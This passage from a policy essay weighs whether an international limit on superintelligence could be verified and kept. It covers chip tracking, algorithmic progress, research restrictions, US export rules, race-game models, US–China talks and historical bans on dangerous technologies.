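Aguirre is more optimistic. He thinks current chips have the features needed for a first version of his plan, and points out that similar technology lets phones reject unapproved software. But these chips might have to resist a government with its own laboratories, whereas a phone mostly has to resist thieves and curious owners. His approach may be good enough to regulate companies in a country that enforces its laws, but the United States and China could not yet rely on it to monitor each other.

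Until better methods exist, inspectors would have to spend much of their time on site. If that were not enough, they could make sure the chips were switched off. This would be easy to verify, but people would lose the benefits of both existing AI and new models.

### Algorithmic progress

Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a constant rate, the time for something that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to require only 10²² is

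ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years at threefold progress,

ln 100 ÷ ln 60 ≈ 1.1 years at sixtyfold progress.

By then, a developer could, without telling anyone, build the equivalent of a model that the treaty now bans. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but more and more ordinary research would need their approval.

Progress would also make the 16 undeclared chips more useful. The next table shows how long it would take before a year of training on them could produce models that need much more computing power today.

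| Computing needed today | At threefold progress | At sixtyfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years | 11 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.8 years | 2.1 years |

These times would probably be longer under a treaty, because researchers made this progress while companies were giving them ever more chips for experiments, and a ban on large training runs would slow them down. The table also concerns abilities that developers have already reached, and nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. Still, a limit on computing alone would weaken every year, and it might become nearly useless within two years if the fastest estimates are right.

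### Restrictions on research

This is why the treaty would restrict research. The restrictions would cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and forbid the rest. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden research.

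To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Some organisations would have auditors on their premises. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that perhaps only a few hundred of the leading companies' 5,000 or so technical staff are essential. The approved list of training methods would also help, since an unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

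Apart from the danger of letting governments police ideas, the most serious objection is that nobody can tell in advance which ideas are dangerous. Google tested the transformer mainly on translation, so a rule broad enough to catch the next invention like it would restrict a great deal of harmless work, and a narrower rule would probably miss it. The number of people involved could also grow well beyond a few hundred. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the chip companies on the researchers' list employ around a million.

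US law is also unclear on whether the government may keep information secret when private citizens have worked it out for themselves. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide the question.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a long ban on superintelligence would fail without such restrictions, because governments would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. They doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They also worry about sudden advances that would give governments no time to adjust. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed to about a seventh, equal to about two years of normal progress. A completely different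 approach to AI might need very little computing from the start.

This is a good answer for a ban that has to last for decades, but it is less convincing for a short pause. Over three years, threefold annual progress would reduce the necessary computing by a factor of

3³ = 27.

Governments could probably deal with that by lowering the thresholds. If progress were sixtyfold a year, the factor after three years would be 216,000, and even a pause that short would need restrictions on research. Supporters of a short moratorium should therefore want to know the true rate of progress before they ask for these powers.

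The answer also shows only that the restrictions would be necessary, not that they would work. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they accept that a few people could explore a new approach on ordinary computers. AI makes secret research harder to detect. Officials can interview researchers about their work, but a company might need far fewer researchers if AI ran most of the experiments.

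### Developments that could make a limit unworkable

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it much harder for governments to restrain AI. Several are political, such as growing dependence on AI or the influence of AI companies, but the technical ones are harder to reverse.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Chips spread to too many places to track | With difficulty |
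| Developers train large models across many small clusters | With difficulty |
| Models become dangerous when people run them for longer | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Somebody releases such a model's weights | Almost impossible |

Large data centres still hold most AI computing power, but as the total number of chips grows, even a small untracked share could become enough for a major training run. Smuggled chips are especially hard to track because they leave fewer records.

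Distributed training, which splits a training run across several clusters, would make scattered chips more dangerous. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s, each too small to require declaration, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks if they worked together without losing any speed. At present they would lose a lot of speed, because ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables in a data centre, but researchers at leading companies are still publishing ways to reduce this loss. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in undeclared clusters, which the draft treaty already does, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett warns that a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

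Inference scaling makes a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers a question. A limit on training doesn't prevent this. However, if a model became dangerous only when it used thousands of chips at once, it would have to run in a large data centre to be dangerous, and inspectors would already be present there.

A dangerous model is much harder to control once somebody has trained it, because a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A company that deleted a model's weights might be unable to prove it, because training produces many copies on different machines and someone might have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. If people have already downloaded the weights, governments would have to monitor every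 cluster able to run them, including small ones.

A limit therefore has to take effect before anyone trains a model that is too dangerous to use freely. It also has to take effect before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because that model could help build a dangerous successor without a large training run. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they did not think existing models could speed up research enough to need monitoring. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research makes that much less certain. A treaty signed now might have to restrict how companies use their current models as well as what they train next, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

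Nobody knows exactly when any of these changes would make a limit impossible. Barnett recommends that governments start with measures that cost little and keep a limit possible. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips, and pay for research on monitoring. These steps would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI development or enforce safety rules.

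### The US rule on remote access to chips

Governments already use some of the powers that a limit would need. Since 2023, US exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese company could rent chips owned by someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule meant to stop companies from evading export controls through data centres in third countries.

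The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. An H100 has 15,824 units, so this is equivalent to

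12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

The threshold is 47 times the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would exempt from declaration. A Chinese company that rented 758 H100s could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days without triggering the rule.

The rule is strict in other ways. Companies can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the centres' computing is counted together. It also applies if the owner of the chips starts serving Chinese customers later. Data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

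The rule shows that the US government can extend its control over chips to other countries without waiting for Congress. It is much weaker evidence that governments could enforce a limit on AI. The rule depends on who the customer is and what the exporter knows, and it does not provide for inspections of how the chips are used. An American company can rent the same chips to train any model.

Export controls can also change quickly in either direction. The new rule formally abolished controls on exporting the weights of some advanced models, which the previous administration had introduced in January 2025 and the current one had never enforced. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Officials had refused such sales by default, and now they review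 each one individually. A lasting limit would need rules that depend less on one government's trade policy.

### From inspections to military force

MIRI's treaty relies first on inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can then request a surprise inspection. If the treaty's governing council agrees, the suspected country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials can search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

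If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage an AI project, seize its chips or attack its data centres, even in a country that never joined the treaty. The force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

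Scher and colleagues want these threats in writing so that governments take them seriously. They cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Those strikes show that countries will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The procedures would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They are the council's only members at the start, and it acts by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own sites and apparently also a ruling against itself. Each would have to watch the other mainly through its own satellites, spies and informants. To make this easier, the treaty forbids members to interfere with satellite monitoring and offers asylum to people who report violations.

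## Would rival states keep to a limit?

Inspections can catch cheating but can't make a government want a limit. Many critics think no major power would want one, because each would gain by breaking it. If its rivals stopped work on superintelligence, a country could win the race alone. If they carried on, it would have to keep working to avoid falling behind. Each country would therefore race whatever the others did, even if everyone would prefer that nobody raced, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

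Lord Markham told the UK House of Lords in January that he took the dangers of superintelligence seriously, but worried even more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first (Hansard, 2026). He thought they could hide the work more easily than a nuclear weapons programme. That claim is doubtful while leading models need enormous data centres, though it could become true as training gets cheaper. Markham was also arguing against a one-sided moratorium, but Lord Hunt, who had called the debate, wanted an international one.

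### A model of two rival countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to challenge the idea that defecting always pays. Two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one country is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to come second. It runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
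- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both countries, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations it works like luck. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the winner paused, there is none. When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

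P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a country's lead.

Take two equally capable countries, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3. Victory is then worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −3. If only one country races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) ≈ 82%,

and its expected payoff is

0.82 × [(0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × 3)] + (0.18 × 0) ≈ 0.33.

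The same method gives its payoff in the other cases.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A country that expects its rival to pause should pause too, because the added risk of ruin from racing would outweigh the better chance of winning. If it expects its rival to race, it should race. Either outcome is stable once both countries expect it. With C = 1, however, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did (0.57 against 0.50 if the rival paused, and 0.28 against 0.06 if it raced), and the critics would be right.

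Roussel and colleagues give names to the four possible situations.

| Situation | What the countries do | When it occurs between these equal countries |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | Never |

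Subversion requires one country to be ahead of the other. Suppose that C is still 3 but the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice. The leader should pause even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which is only just worth the risk. It would join the pause only if C were above about 3.6. Export controls that hold China back might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

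A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the equal countries can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that new technology spreads slowly, coming second might not be so bad, and governments would have less reason to race.

Whether a government races depends largely on how it compares catastrophe with defeat. A government that considered domination by its rival as bad as human extinction would have a C of 0 when W is 1, and would race. Leaders have sometimes risked their countries' destruction to avoid defeat, so a C as low as 3 is plausible even for extinction.

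### How far the assumptions hold

In the payoffs, a mutual pause still ends with one country safely building superintelligence, so "pausing" means developing it slowly, with safety research guaranteed to succeed. A country that pauses also keeps an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races. Neither would be true under a moratorium that stopped development.

Suppose instead that a country can't win if it stops, and that a world where both stop is worth 0.5 to each, halfway between victory and defeat. The table shows the minimum probability a country would have to assign to its rival stopping for stopping to be the better choice.

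| C | Confidence needed in the original model | Confidence needed if pausing means stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | Stopping is never better |
| 3 | 48% | 81% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | None | 27% |

Safe harmony no longer occurs in the last column. In this version of the model, stopping doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe if the rival races anyway, so a country whose rival races always does better to race too. A real moratorium would therefore need more trust than the published results suggest, although it would still be worthwhile if a catastrophe would do enough harm.

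The model also has only two countries. They do have most of the computing power, but a country may have to trust several rivals. If it thinks each of five has an independent 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all five will is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be less feasible with more players. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, but acknowledge that a president facing an election may not act in the country's long-term interest.

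In the model, each country has only two options and chooses once. In practice, governments could also keep building while spending more on safety, as Amodei proposes, and they could respond to cheating. A country that discovered a secret project early might restart its own work before it had lost much, so pausing would be less risky than it is in the model. This depends on the country detecting cheating quickly and keeping enough staff and equipment to restart.

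The assumption of shared catastrophe is reasonable for an AI that seizes power worldwide, but not for an accident that wrecks only the developer's own power grid. The countries also have to agree about the danger. If one puts C at 5 and an equal rival puts it at 1, the rival races, and the worried country is then better off racing too.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure by judgement rather than from a survey, after looking at median forecasts of around 5% for extinction and much higher estimates for less complete disasters. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost in speed, equal countries would need a C of about 2.9, instead of 1.6, to sustain a mutual pause. At a 30% risk, they would need only 0.6.

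Two of the paper's seven authors, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. This is a reason to look carefully at the numbers in the paper's algebra, though anyone can check the algebra itself. It also matters for the paper's claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. The evidence for this includes the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later removed the word "safety" from the US institute's name.

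### Enmity, information and trust

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of why racers might take risks that none of them wants. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

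If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n),

or zero if this is negative. Here n is the number of teams, and μ is the range over which their capabilities vary. When μ is 1, the formula gives these results:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

Knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. In the model, if two teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes less care over safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for a treaty that depends on openness, but inspectors could confirm that a data centre was idle without publishing how good its owner's AI systems were. The model also gives the teams no way to agree to stop, and it assumes that teams with maximum enmity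 consider no outcome, including disaster, worse than their rival's success.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing also imply that racing is dangerous. People who want the United States to race generally think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China and Russia might attack American data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Racing would increase all these dangers by forcing people to work fast and in secret.

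On this view the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is better when

10q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 11%.

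With these numbers, even poor inspections would be enough. But the numbers are only an illustration, and the result comes from valuing restraint five times as much as racing alone. A government that expected to win quickly and safely would choose different numbers.

Katzke and Futerman also explain how a rational government might make the wrong choice. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will then build it, even though humanity would be safer if neither country did. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

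Such agreements are rare because a country needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be sure of compliance, but the rival will refuse if inspection exposes secrets that would help in a war. This problem is smallest when a technology looks different from civilian ones and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think superintelligence would meet both, since projects to build it would be huge and nobody would yet rely on it. Their view is less plausible now that companies develop their strongest models in the same data centres, and for some of the same customers, as their ordinary products.

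### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments held a new AI dialogue in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the new dialogue took place even as President Trump publicly rejected restrictions on AI. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that Xi thought they had more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete.

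During the visit, the United States and China agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but that nobody had said which kinds of incident would justify using it. According to the White House, the countries also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and China still used "AI" in its own.

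Before the next summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

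When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target would technically meet the requirement to take part.

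None of these agreements limits what either country may build. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips continued. The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met.

Xi's language is closer than Trump's to the case for restraint, but it is also what one would expect from the country that is behind, since China would gain if the United States slowed down. Xi has not promised that Chinese companies will stop trying to build superintelligence. Calling for human control commits a government to very little, because hardly anyone opposes it.

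These events fit two situations in the model. The countries may be racing because each thinks victory is worth the risk, or because each expects the other to race. Their behavior would differ only if one offered a halt that both could verify, and neither has publicly done so. The talks might make such an offer easier. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they could already detect most tests from a distance, and the treaty let them keep building bombs.

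### The Paris Call and the British position

Smaller groups have made their own promises. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

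The British government does not support a moratorium either. Baroness Lloyd, the minister replying to Lord Hunt in January, described the government's research, testing and international work but offered no plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence. She said that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depended on being competitive in a world that uses AI. Ministers have since opposed Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

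Some peers who wanted a moratorium did not expect one soon. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium would be highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under Trump and might obstruct others. Lord Hunt was more hopeful. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

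A company that promises to stop if everyone else does sounds like a player in a trust dilemma. But the promise requires nothing of the company until somebody organises the others. It would be more convincing if companies published their conditions, accepted inspections to show when these had been met, and named the projects they would halt.

### Technologies that governments and scientists have given up

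People have agreed to leave dangerous technologies alone before. Four cases show what has helped such agreements last.

| Technology | What people gave up | How visible violations are | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Developing, making and stockpiling them | Hard to see, since laboratories look much alike | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Nuclear weapons | Acquiring them, for all but five members | Usually visible, with some serious failures | Nine countries have them |
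| Human germline editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Hard to see in a private clinic | Three known births |
| Mirror life | Building mirror-image bacteria | Hard to see in a small laboratory | Nobody is known to have built any |

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and most of the world later joined a 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

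The resemblance to AI is uncomfortable, because harmless and forbidden work used similar equipment and the Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades on a treaty without inspections. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Secrecy helped sustain that belief, which gave the Soviets a reason to continue even though the United States had stopped. Nixon's armed forces also had little need for the weapons he gave up, because they had nuclear ones. A country that thinks superintelligence would win a war has no comparable substitute.

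**Nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and more than half a century later only nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end their programmes. Nuclear programmes are hard to hide because enrichment plants and reactors are large and bomb tests shake the ground. But inspectors who regularly visited Iraq in the 1980s missed a major secret programme, and North Korea joined the treaty, left it and tested a bomb in 2006.

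Like enriched uranium, AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and the nuclear record is good evidence that powerful countries can restrain weaker ones. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their weapons while the other members go without. A limit on superintelligence would have to bind the countries leading in AI, and the nuclear record is much poorer evidence that powerful countries will restrain themselves.

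**Human germline editing** means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that future generations inherit. By 2020, at least 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had tried to edit to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. His case came to light largely because he wanted recognition, which the people running a secret AI project would not want.

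This restraint has lasted without international inspectors, but no government expects embryo editing to give it a military advantage, and parents can often avoid inherited diseases by testing embryos instead. Commercial interest is also returning. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

Lord Hunt mentioned a related British rule, proposed in 1984 by a committee led by Mary Warnock, that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. He said that scientists at the time could keep embryos alive for only two days. The rule therefore hardly restricted researchers at first, which supports the case for banning superintelligence early. By 2016 scientists could keep embryos alive for 13 days, and in 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket opposition to going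 past 14. British law still sets the limit at 14 days, so the legal rule has so far outlasted the professional one.

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but living things normally build their proteins from one form and their DNA from the other. Scientists might eventually build "mirror" bacteria, in which all of this is reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. They recommended that nobody build them without compelling evidence of safety. Some of the 38 had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought that building one was at least ten years away.

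The scientists' call not to create mirror bacteria is the closest match to refusing superintelligence. Like superintelligence, mirror bacteria do not exist, a single release could harm everyone, and their inventors would have no special protection. The scientists also wanted to allow useful work that stops short of mirror bacteria, such as making individual mirror molecules for medicines, much as supporters of narrow AI want to keep protein predictors. The main difference is in demand, since only a few laboratories wanted mirror bacteria, while some of the world's richest companies want superintelligence and have raised hundreds of billions of dollars on the promise of better AI.

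Substitutes can reduce demand for a banned technology. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer worked partly because chemical companies found replacements for the gases it banned. It took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, although Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that every country signed within two years. Narrow AI could substitute for superintelligence only where it does the job well. It already works well for proteins and weather, but not for most office work, and no narrow system would replace a weapon that generals thought decisive.

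### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom has suggested that bans on technology can only delay it. His technological completion conjecture, from *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. Each discovery makes others easier, and given enough time, somebody is likely to have both the means and a reason to take the next step.

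The conjecture gives no date. Superintelligence could arrive in 2030 or 2300 without contradicting it, so the conjecture is an objection to a permanent ban but hardly to a moratorium. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. If people could cure ageing with narrow AI, they would have that capability without building a superintelligence. Nobody could confirm the conjecture by pointing to technologies that people have already built.

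Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, collected examples of restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). They include human cloning, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. US regulators blocked trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Her examples show that people can hold back valuable technologies for decades, sometimes without a treaty and sometimes for poor reasons. They are weaker evidence about a technology that could give a state military superiority, and they can't show which technologies people will resist permanently.

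Rivals have occasionally given up something of great military value. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, because each feared that a good shield would tempt the other to strike first. They could check much of this by satellite. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar in Siberia that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew, mainly because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, which had never been part of the agreement.
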